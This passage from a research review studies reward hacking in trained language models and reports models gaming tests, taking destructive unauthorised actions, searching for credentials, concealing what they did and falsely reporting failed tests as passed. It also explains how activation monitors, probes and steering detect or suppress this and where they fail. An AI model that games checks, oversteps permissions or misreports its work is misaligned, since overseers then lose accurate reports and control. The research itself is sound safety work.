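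The hack rate also rises during training, so the score is useful only if it adds information beyond a count of current hacks. To check this, the researchers took 200 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from before sustained hacking began and sorted them by both measures. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
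| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores went on to hack 37% of the time, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores. Using the current hack rate alone to predict later hacking would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

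However, the table does not hold the training step constant. Suppose one checkpoint comes from step 40 and another from step 140, and both hack 2% of the time. The later one probably has a higher score, and if most runs start hacking around step 164, it is also much closer to when hacking starts. A forecaster who knew only the step number could make the same prediction, just as a turn counter can be mistaken for a progress signal within a run. A stronger test would compare checkpoints from the same step in runs that start hacking at different times.

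The same problem affects a second result. Beigi and colleagues also asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to coding and measured how often its replies were misaligned. A straight line fitted to the PRIME score accounted for 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints. The researchers acknowledge that this fit could arise simply because both quantities rise over training, so they rely instead on timing, since PRIME rose about 45 steps before misalignment did.

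Comparisons between models give the score some support. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters finished training with a score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. The 7-billion version finished at 0.62 and 48%, and the 14-billion version at 0.78 and 65%. But Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, and its hack rate was 48%, the same as the 7-billion Qwen model's, so a model can apparently learn more about exploits than it uses.

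The score could be less useful for stronger models. In all three model families tested, the version trained to follow instructions finished with a higher score than the base version. A frontier model can probably recognise an always-equal object as a cheat before this kind of training begins, in which case its score would start high and have little room to rise.

### Changing the reward partway through

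The best evidence that the score tracks more than training time comes from experiments that changed the reward. At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40% and the score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

With random rewards, the score fell to about 0.15 within 70 steps, close to its level in an honest model, whereas a measure of elapsed training would have kept rising. In three other copies, the researchers blocked two exploits and left one available. Hacking shifted to the remaining exploit, which made up 85% to 91% of hacks in each copy. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. General improvement at coding would not explain why this ability grew for whichever exploit was left available.

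Under the gold reward, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the score stayed above 0.7. After 80 steps the researchers restored the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original training. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that the gold reward suppressed the behaviour but left the underlying ability intact.

As a forecast, though, the score was wrong throughout those 80 steps. In the original training, a score above 0.55 meant that sustained hacking was about 20 steps away, but here the score was higher than that and the hack rate was 3%. The score also stayed at about 0.73 when the researchers blocked all three exploits. It therefore indicates what the model might do if the tests rewarded hacking, and its forecasts hold only while the tests remain exploitable. A company that had just repaired its tests could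 better judge the repair by the hack rate, though the score would still be a reason not to reintroduce the loophole.

### Reading the components from activations

Beigi and colleagues read the components from the model's activations at step 200, using the judges' scores of its replies as labels. For each component, they found a direction that separated high-scoring from low-scoring examples. On held-out examples, the AUROC was 0.86 for judging correctness, 0.90 for predicting what the tests accept, and 0.85 for explaining exploits. When they held out a whole type of exploit, the figures fell slightly, to 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. Directions built from shuffled labels performed near chance.

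The signals were also present when the model's reasoning did not mention the component but its direct replies revealed it. This suggests that the activations contain more than a record of what the model has just written. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss these cases.

Beigi and colleagues then removed all three directions from the activations while the model worked. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed random directions or ones built from shuffled labels. On coding tasks without the exploitable tests, accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. Removing a direction associated with coding success instead reduced it to 44%, so the PRIME directions do not just represent general coding ability.

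Removing the directions also suppressed answers that passed the incomplete tests and partly solved the task, and it increased ordinary failures. These partly honest answers had become more common during training before outright hacking became dominant. The directions therefore seem to influence how the model adapts its work to the tests in general, including by cheating. Honest programmers also use failing tests to decide what to fix, so an alarm based on these directions might go off during ordinary test-driven work.

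The researchers built the activation directions from the model at step 200, 36 steps after sustained hacking began, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. This shows that the information was present at step 96, but nobody watching the training then could have used it as a warning, because they could not yet have had the direction needed to read it.

The readings also came from the fixed assessment questions, in which the model was given a finished answer and a question about it. The model was not carrying out an exploit of its own. Such readings could be used to test each checkpoint regularly, but a monitor could not use them to detect cheating in the model's current run.

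For regular checks during training, it is unclear what activations add beyond the model's answers to direct questions. The activation signals appeared only four to seven steps before the signals from direct questions, and that comparison depends on the thresholds used for two different kinds of measurement. Direct questions also require no access to the network's internals. Activations would have a clearer advantage if a model learned to give misleading answers, but these experiments did not train it to do that.

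### Preparing a warning in advance

For a monitor to give a live warning, its developers must set its directions and alarm threshold before hacking begins. They also need to know how often it raises an alarm in training runs where hacking never becomes common. A direction built at step 200 of one run might work in the next, but developers would need to test this on a new run with the direction and threshold already fixed.

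Ustaomeroglu and Qu showed that a detector can be ready before hacking becomes common. They built theirs from the original model, and it still worked without changes after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. The environment and the trained model came from Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a project at the UK's AI Security Institute. However, the examples prepared for the detector covered the same kinds of exploit that the model later used, and hacking was already common by the time of the test, with the model cheating 37.5% of the time on one set of 64 problems. The result does not show whether the detector would have raised an alarm at step 50, or how far ahead of widespread hacking an alarm would have come.

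Other groups have built directions without waiting for a model to hack. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, took a "shortcut" direction from a model before reinforcement learning, but the direction's score rose with the hack rate rather than before it. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a "going badly" state that precedes a hack, and the direction for this state can be built without examples of hacking.

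The most complete test of a prepared monitor concerns a related problem, emergent misalignment. This occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for this in four open models. The models were trained on example answers, so there was no reward to exploit.

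Before training, they found seven directions in each model's activations, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations and measured the movement along each direction:

Δ*s*ₜ = (*h*ₜ − *h*₀) · *d*,

where *h*ₜ is the average activation at step *t*, *h*₀ is the average before training, and *d* is the direction for one trait. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, converted the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The alarm went off when the prediction exceeded 6%.

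On 468 checkpoints from training runs with new datasets, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.989, missing 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 5 of the 251 safe ones. But it gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged 4 before their behaviour changed, 16 at the same checkpoint and 4 afterwards, with an average lead of 0.4 steps.

All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so some might count as early warnings. Even so, the monitor was useful to Nghiem and colleagues mainly for deciding when to run a more resource-intensive behavioural test.

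Preparing the monitor also required suitable earlier runs. One version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been used to fit it. After the researchers refitted it with runs from that model, it missed 16.4%. To monitor for reward hacking, a company would probably also need earlier runs of a similar model, including some in which hacking became common.

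*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models on data containing different shares of incorrect examples. A feature associated with misalignment became active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while misaligned behaviour appeared only when the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. This shows that an internal measure can respond to a smaller share of incorrect data than a behavioural test. But because the comparison is between models trained on different mixtures, it doesn't show how many training steps of warning the feature would give.

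### Forecasts from behaviour alone

An internal warning also has to work better than counting hacks. Reinforcement learning produces many attempts at every step, so even a low hack rate is easy to notice if someone can recognise the exploit. With 257 independent attempts per step and a hack rate of 1%, the chance of at least one hack in a given step is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁷, or about 92%. A current hack rate below 5%, as in the top row of Beigi's forecast table, can therefore still be noticeable.

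The time between the first hacks and widespread hacking depends partly on how common the hacks were to begin with. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the training-tools company Prime Intellect, measured this in a deliberately simple case. A small Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for including a certain word. The company repeated the experiment with different words.

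| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to take over, though rarer hacks take longer.

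These results suggest a simpler explanation for the quick rebound in Beigi's experiment. The model was still hacking 3% of the time when the incomplete tests returned, and that small habit alone could have led it back to hacking within 22 steps. In the forest stories, words that started between 1.56% and 7.81% took over in 11 to 18 steps, though the model and task were different.

Prime Intellect also measured how much the hidden reward varied within each batch of stories. The variation peaked within two steps of when half the stories contained the word. This is expected because an all-or-nothing reward earned with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is 0.5. The peak therefore coincides with the takeover and cannot be used to predict it.

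The starting rate of hacking is a less reliable guide to when hacking will become common if other parts of the training change. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems in 325 runs and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of the attempts. Models that hacked more at the start sometimes took longer to reach this point. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each problem, and it varied between repeats with identical settings.

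Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's internals. It gives each problem a probability of a correct answer, a hack or some other result, draws simulated attempts, and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

*S*ₜ₊₁ ∝ α*S*ₜ + β,

where *S*ₜ holds the probabilities, α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β adds the influence of attempts at other problems. Suppose a problem has a 10% chance of a hack, α multiplies that chance by 1.5, and β adds 0.02, while the other results stay the same. The hack's share becomes 0.17 out of a total of 1.07, or about 16%. The simulator learns α and β from real training runs, and both depend on which attempts it has just drawn.

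After learning from ten runs of a small model, SimHack predicted the typical onset of hacking for eight new training set-ups of a larger model, with a median error of 11.3%. Predicting the onset from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%. For an onset at step 164, that is about 39 steps, roughly equal to the 40-step lead in Beigi's averaged results. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ, but it suggests that a lead of that size needs testing on many individual runs.

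Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose the order of the model's training problems. The chosen orders delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The simulator's forecast is available before training starts, earlier than any signal from activations that change during training. But SimHack needs a hack detector and earlier runs on the same pool of problems with the same loophole, so an internal signal would be more useful for an exploit that nobody knows how to recognise.

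Some hacks are too rare to count even when researchers know what to look for. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate their frequency by giving a model the opening words of another model's reasoning towards an exploit. Suppose the model cheats in 1 of 10 attempts after a given opening, but is 1,000 times less likely than the other model to write that opening. Those attempts then contribute an estimated hack rate of 0.1/1,000, or 0.01%.

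At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low, but its trend was more useful. By roughly training step 14, the trend ranked all six cases in which an exploit later became common above the ten in which it did not. EleutherAI calls this test too easy because it mostly distinguished a model trained on examples of exploits from models trained on other material.

The estimates may have failed because the early hacks did not begin with a plan to cheat. In 62.5% of the successful exploits at checkpoint 15, the reasoning contained no words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%. EleutherAI says the early exploits look accidental and the later ones look deliberate, though it trained its model on examples rather than with rewards.

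If reinforcement learning follows the same course, another possible explanation for the order of events in the PRIME study is that a few accidental hacks earn high rewards, the model then learns to recognise why they work, and hacking becomes common afterwards. The model's ability to explain exploits would still give a warning before the hack rate reached 25%, but only after the first successful hacks. A monitor could have caught those hacks by comparing the proxy reward with the gold reward on a sample of answers.

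## What steering experiments show about cause

A signal can appear before an exploit without contributing to it. In the invented run, the three time-zone tests that kept failing might make a desperation signal rise in turn 7 and, by a separate route, lead the agent to look for the grader in turn 8. The signal would then predict the search, but removing the signal would not prevent it.

Steering can separate these possibilities because researchers change the activations while keeping the task the same. They usually give the dose α as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer, so a dose of −0.25 subtracts a vector a quarter of that length. Natural changes along the direction may be much smaller, so steering results alone don't show how much influence those changes have.

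### Calm before destructive actions

Anthropic used steering to study destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers took real coding transcripts in which the model had done something hard to reverse without permission, such as overwriting another developer's branch or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model write new continuations under steering. They counted how often the model stopped to deliberate and how often it issued a destructive command.

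Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did steering towards the personality traits "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". The researchers built the directions for these traits by prompting models to play different characters. These results match the pattern in the unsteered sessions and are evidence that the states influence the behaviour rather than just accompany it.

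Steering probably influenced destructive behaviour through its effect on deliberation, since thinking first generally made destructive actions less likely. However, steering changed both, and Anthropic does not report a test that held deliberation constant. The researchers also chose these three groups of vectors from a large panel because their effects were reliable, and they used an earlier version of the model that took destructive actions more often.

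### Steering a sense of failure

Anthropic saw desperation rise before some of Mythos Preview's reward hacks, but did not steer with it in those runs. *Breaking Bad* provides the closest causal test. Three open models wrote stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a backup, going well or badly. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gives a direction the researchers call task badness, which is roughly the reverse of a progress signal. When they told a model that its fix had failed *N* times and that the test run had taken *M* seconds, the task badness reading rose with *N*, up to about ten failures, but not with *M*.

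The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test file, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2%. On one task, where the unsteered model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the task badness direction at doses of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5 reduced cheating to 83%, 39%, 10% and 0%. On another task, where the model cheated 41% of the time, adding the direction at doses of 0.125 and 0.25 raised cheating to 75% and 87%.

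The researchers also subtracted other directions on the first task, at a dose of 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random | About 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

A random direction is not a sufficient control, because subtracting nostalgia prevented some cheating even though it has no obvious connection with failing tests. The effect of desperation is therefore better measured against 83% than against 97%. Task badness still had a much larger effect than desperation or nostalgia, although each rate comes from repeated attempts at a single task.

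The strongest dose, −0.5, eliminated cheating because the model mistook failure for success. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. A hack rate that counts only edits to the tests would make this look like a complete success. Checking the model on the solvable version of the task wouldn't reveal the problem either, because there the model was right to believe it had passed.

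Even the moderate doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a hack, which was 2.3% of the activation's length. A dose of 0.125 raised the cheating rate from 41% to 75%, so if the effect were proportional to the dose, the natural rise would add only about 6 percentage points. This is a rough guess, since nobody has tested such small doses. The researchers also point out that steering at a single layer probably understates the influence of the natural state.

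Two other models showed partly similar effects. GPT-OSS-20B was tested on programming problems with a forbidden function that returned the answer. Subtracting task badness at 0.10 reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it at 0.05 did not increase cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, adding task badness increased cheating on the contradictory tests, and subtracting it reduced cheating. Steering had no effect in a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, perhaps because the instructions did not make clear whether copying was allowed.

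### Why the sign of a warning can change

In these experiments, a negative state made Qwen cheat more and made Mythos Preview take fewer destructive actions. The two results fit together if a positive state makes a model continue on its current course and a negative state makes it look for another. A model working on impossible tests is attempting an honest repair, and the alternative may be to edit the tests. If a model is about to delete files without permission, the alternative may be to stop and ask.

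Qwen's behaviour under moderate steering supports this explanation. When steering reduced task badness, the model kept submitting honest fixes up to the submission limit in runs where it didn't cheat, but it gave up on honest fixes sooner when steering increased task badness. It recognised that the tests were contradictory equally often in both cases, so steering seems to have changed its persistence rather than its understanding of the problem.

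*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar effect in the smaller Qwen3-8B. It used conversations in which the model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as including a dash. The direction is the difference between activations after and before the paragraph satisfies the rule. Steering towards the "after" side made the model backtrack less on mathematics problems and write fewer comments in its code, while steering the other way made it reconsider more often. However, *Breaking Bad* built a direction by the same method and found it nearly perpendicular to task badness, so the two directions may represent different things even though both affect persistence.

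If this explanation is right, a monitor needs information about what the agent is doing to interpret a progress signal. A "going well" signal would be reassuring in turn 5 of the invented run, when the agent is repairing the parser, but not when its next command would overwrite someone else's work.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes instead that the model represents its situation and the emotion vectors capture only part of that representation. In human writing, running out of options often goes with desperate language, and having a clear path goes with confident language. Desperation would then fall when the model finds any path, including a hack. This could also explain why paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect on destructive actions, since both might make the model treat the situation as calling for care.

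Peiris suggests applying the emotion vectors to the sessions in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, for which Anthropic reported only features and verbalizer outputs. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss such cases. Peiris also suggests checking whether features for reward hacking become active before or alongside desperation. Even if they do, desperation could still be a cause of the hack and not, as Peiris infers, only a correlate of the situation. An early recognition of the situation could produce desperation, which could then make cheating more likely.

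*Breaking Bad* offers some evidence on this question by splitting task badness into two parts. The "mood" part lies within the space spanned by 53 emotion directions, and the "task" part is the remainder. Subtracting the mood part reduced cheating from 97% to 33%, while subtracting an equal amount of the task part reduced it to 70%. This suggests that the emotional part is not merely a by-product. It does not refute Peiris, though, because the emotion directions also come from stories and may include situations that usually accompany each emotion in them.

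### Two ways to stop a credential search

Steering with Anthropic's transgression signals had a more complicated effect than steering with its emotion vectors. In the session where Mythos Preview searched for signing credentials, suppressing the feature for "unsafe and risky code" reduced the search, but so did amplifying it. If the feature simply drove the search, amplifying it should have increased the search.

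When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model did not consider inspecting the supervising process and continued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature often led the model to stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse to continue. This happened at steering strengths well below those that made the model's output incoherent, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only with stronger amplification. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its bad connotations, so a small increase primes the model for the action and a large one triggers a refusal. In support of this, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity is weak, since even the top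 three have a cosine of only 0.13 with the feature, which means that each shares less than 2% of its squared length with it.

A rise in this feature could therefore come before either a search or a refusal. Its strength might help a monitor tell them apart if refusals reliably came with higher readings, but without steering the feature may never reach the levels that caused refusals. Researchers who tested only amplification could also wrongly conclude that the feature is purely protective, because they would see credential searching fall.

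### When a probe predicts but does not control

*Emotion steering moves cheat* describes attempts to steer cheating in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and to suppress it with probes. In the main scenario, the model plays a coding assistant on its eighth and last attempt to fix an impossible test, under threat of shutdown if it fails. It can cheat by setting a variable that marks its solution as verified, which it did in 26% of 50 unsteered responses. Steering towards "calm" and "confident" raised this to 44%, and steering away from them lowered it to 4%.

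Here the positive state increased cheating, unlike in *Breaking Bad*. In a second scenario, where the model could copy an answer from a stored file, it cheated 46% of the time without steering, 8% when steered towards calm and confidence, and 0% when steered away from them. The same steering can therefore increase one kind of cheating and reduce another on much the same task.

The author then trained linear probes to predict cheating from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 when the training and test data covered the same conditions. The AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52 when the author held out one of the 17 combinations of scenario and steering at a time. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the condition, much as the failure probes discussed earlier had learned to recognise hard tasks.

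Another probe read activations during the response. Its score peaked about halfway through cheating answers and stayed flat in honest ones. The author subtracted this probe's direction from the activations at every token and had two Claude models judge the results under three conditions. The cheating rate changed by no more than 10 percentage points in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it fell 30 points by Claude Opus's judgments, but Claude Sonnet's judgments showed a slight rise under the same condition.

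A probe can predict cheating perfectly without reading the quantity that causes it. Suppose a model cheats whenever an internal quantity *x* is above 1, and later layers keep a copy, *y*, that the model uses to explain its actions. A probe trained on those layers may learn to read *y*. Setting *y* to zero would stop the probe from flagging the cheating but would not change *x* or the cheating itself.

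Subtracting a direction built from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions reduced cheating, in one condition from 65% to 20%. This contradicts the same study's conclusion that adding directions controls cheating while subtracting them does not. The source of the directions more likely explains the difference, since one kind came from stories and the other from a classifier trained on the model's answers. The study also applied them at different layers. Directions found in a model's activations can also work as controls, since removing the PRIME directions reduced hacking.

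The evidence is also noisy. On a sample of 100 responses, the two judges agreed about cheating with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In the suppression experiment, Sonnet counted 80% of the unsteered responses in the main scenario as cheating and Opus counted 33%, while the earlier figure for that scenario was 26%. The swing from 4% to 44% is more trustworthy than the absolute rates because one judge labelled all those responses using the same method, but it comes from a single small model. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with language models.

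### The cost of steering coding agents

*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, derives its steering direction from examples of cheating and reports steering's effect on honest work. It covers 103 coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, which *Breaking Bad* also used. One version of the method subtracts the "cheating direction" only while the model reads its prompt, and the other also subtracts it while the model writes.

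| Steering | Cheating rate | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Prompt and response | 1.0% | 13.5% |

When the prompt was steered, the agent cheated on about four fewer tasks and solved about 11 fewer legitimately. When both were steered, it cheated on about seven fewer and solved about ten fewer legitimately. Some of the fall in cheating may therefore come from a general loss of ability, because a less capable agent may also be worse at carrying out a shortcut.

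On a subset of tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, steering only the prompt eliminated cheating, while steering both the prompt and the response left a cheating rate of 6.3%. According to the thesis, the success of prompt-only steering suggests that the model mostly commits to cheating while reading the prompt. If so, a warning could come before the agent writes any tokens. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* also found that steering on the prompt gave a better combination of hack rate and accuracy than steering on the response.

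These results do not show that the model has already made the decision at that stage. Changing how a model reads its task affects everything it writes afterwards, just as a clearer instruction would, so it could prevent a decision that the model would otherwise have made much later. The Gemma-2-2B probes performed at chance on held-out conditions, which fits this explanation, although that study used a different model and different tasks.

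The loss of honest solutions is not inevitable. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, steered Qwen3.5-27B with a cap, which changes an activation only when it extends too far in the hacking direction:

*a* → *a* − max(0, *p* − τ)*v*,

where *v* is the hacking direction scaled to length 1, *p* = *v* · *a* is the reading along it, and τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 3, a reading of 5 falls to 3, while a reading of 2 stays the same. Without steering, the model hacked 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less without a significant change in the solve rate. A written list of principles against reward hacking did about as well, reducing it to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable in long runs.

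Meek and colleagues also found that the directions for passages in which the model commits to a hack and passages in which it declines one are fairly similar (cosine 0.35), perhaps because both kinds of passage occur when the model is about to finish its turn. They therefore built their steering direction from the difference between the two. A detector that used only the hack direction might respond partly to the approach of any decision, including an honest one.

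Successful steering does not confirm that a direction's label is correct either. Meek and colleagues obtained their best result, no hacking and a solve rate of 82%, with a vector they had optimised for the purpose but could not interpret. In *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a direction contrasting vampires with werewolves eliminated reward hacking as completely as one contrasting hacks with honest solutions. The random control left a hack rate of 9.4%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training. That experiment used the vectors to sort examples during training, not to steer a finished model, but it also shows the need for controls that are meaningful but unrelated to hacking.

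### What a known cause adds to a warning

An internal state can help cause cheating and still be a poor warning of it. In GPT-OSS, subtracting task badness reduced cheating, but task badness was as high in honest runs that were failing as in runs that were about to cheat. The state may make cheating more likely in both kinds of run, while something else determines which ones cheat. A signal that doesn't influence cheating can also be a good warning, as long as it keeps accompanying the behaviour. In Qwen, task badness influenced cheating and also gave some warning of it, since its rise before the hack separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77.

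Evidence that a signal contributes to cheating is a reason to expect it to work in new settings, because it should remain relevant wherever the same mechanism operates. A signal that only accompanies cheating may become useless when the task changes. But the mechanism can change too, as it seems to have done when Gemma-4-31B could copy a competitor's work. A signal that influences cheating can also influence other behavior. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that steering Qwen3.6-27B along a direction for automated grading changed how often it hacked its reward, but also affected falsehoods and violent actions.

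Further training can also change a signal's effect. Anthropic cut transcripts just before a misaligned action and had the pretrained and final versions of Mythos Preview continue them. The final version cheated on tasks more often, but deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because the effect of steering with a feature often changed during training. Developers would therefore need to repeat a steering test on each new version of a model before relying on the result.

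A causal signal would be useful in practice because a monitor could respond to an alarm by adjusting the agent's state and letting it continue. The cap used by Meek and colleagues comes closest to this, since it acts only when a reading crosses a threshold. But it applies from the start of the run, and the final hack rates do not show how long before a hack it first had an effect. To test the cap as a response to a warning, researchers would need to leave the agent alone until the alarm, steer only from that point, and compare the results with runs in which the alarm sounded but nobody intervened. In the invented run, an alarm in turn 9 would come after the agent had read the stored answers, and lowering its internal signal of failure might no longer stop it from using them.

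## False alarms and what they cost

An alarm that pauses or steers an agent will sometimes interrupt an honest run. The share of alarms that are false depends on the detector's error rates and on how rare hacking is.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks and hacks 0.5% of them, or 50. A detector catches 80% of the hacks, or 40, and also flags 1% of the 9,950 honest runs, or about 100. Only 40 of the roughly 140 alarms are right, about 29%. In general, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

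precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the hack rate, *r* is the share of hacks caught and *f* is the false-positive rate. The table keeps *r* at 80% and *f* at 1% and varies the hack rate. The named models' rates come from the Gray Swan test.

| Hack rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 99% |
| 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 77% |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 39% |
| 0.5% | 29% |
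| 0.01% | 0.8% |

As models cheat less, a larger share of the same detector's alarms will be false.

A real detector has error rates very close to those in the example. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reflection AI probe that reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token. The probe is meant to detect users getting help with cyberattacks rather than reward hacking. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 80.2% of harmful conversations and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones. About 45% of the test conversations were harmful, so more than 98% of its alarms were right. If only 0.5% had been harmful, 29% of its alarms would have been right at the same error rates.

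Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward-hacking detector raised 14 false alarms on 275 answers. At that rate, if 0.5% of answers were hacks, about 9% of the detector's alarms would be correct. The share may be higher in ordinary work, where prompts rarely name the loopholes as theirs did.

### Many chances to be wrong

A monitor that checks an agent after every turn can raise a false alarm at any of them. If the false-alarm rate is 0.1% per turn and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run of 200 turns is

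1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

About 18% of honest runs would therefore set off the alarm. If 0.5% of runs involved hacking and the monitor caught 80% of those, only about 2% of the flagged runs would be hacks. To flag no more than 1% of honest runs, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per turn, or one in 20,000 honest turns.

Turns in a real run are not independent. An agent that is repairing a security flaw may look suspicious in every turn, so false alarms can cluster in a few runs. In the extreme case, one honest run in 1,000 sets off the alarm at every turn and the others never do. The rate per turn is still 0.1%, but the monitor flags 0.1% of honest runs instead of the 18% expected if turns were independent. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on whole runs.

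Alfano and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 1% or 5% of a set of harmless conversations. A conversation counted as flagged if the probe raised an alarm anywhere in it. They then tested the probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens. It flagged 0.09% of them at the stricter threshold and 0.56% at the looser one. These rates are encouraging because the probe had many chances to raise a false alarm in these sessions. But 0.09% is only three sessions, and even a detector that flagged none of the 3,217 could have an underlying false-positive rate of up to about 0.12%.

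### The price of an earlier warning

Suppose 10,000 agents attempt the task from the invented run, and 50 of them will cheat. In turn 8, 40 of those 50 list the folders around the project, but so do 400 honest agents who are stuck, so an alarm at that point is right 9% of the time. If the 40 cheaters and only 20 honest agents go on to open the grading folder, an alarm in turn 9 is right 67% of the time. By turn 10, perhaps two honest agents write code that looks like stored answers, as the 40 cheaters do, and an alarm is right 95% of the time. These numbers are made up, but later alarms are likely to be right more often whenever a hack begins with steps that honest agents also take.

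Lowering the threshold has a similar drawback. A rising score can cross a lower threshold sooner, but more of the honest runs cross it too. The table compares the two settings of the misuse probe. Here, a passage is a part of a conversation that contains one request, action or explanation.

| | Stricter setting | Looser setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 0.98% | 5.44% |
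| Harmful passages caught | 65.0% | 93.1% |
| Precision if 0.5% of conversations are harmful | 29% | 8% |

Even at the looser setting, most alarms did not come early. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came before the first harmful passage in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. The other 168 had no alarm. The 279 early alarms may include real warnings, false alarms that happened to fall in harmful conversations, and detections of harm that the labels had missed. Alfano and colleagues read passages from harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the labels called harmless, and many appeared harmful. Any measurement of lead time has the same problem, because a false alarm in a run that later turns into a hack looks just like an early warning.

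A monitor can also wait for more evidence before it raises an alarm. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Anthropic that detects attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One alarm blocks the rest of the response, so they averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to prevent a single odd token from triggering it. Suppose harmless tokens score −2 and the alarm sounds when the average rises above 0. One stray token with a score of 8 gives an average of (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which doesn't trigger the alarm. If the text turns harmful and every token scores +2 from then on, the average rises above 0 at the ninth harmful token. This delay is small unless the exploit is only a line or two long.

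### Honest work that looks suspicious

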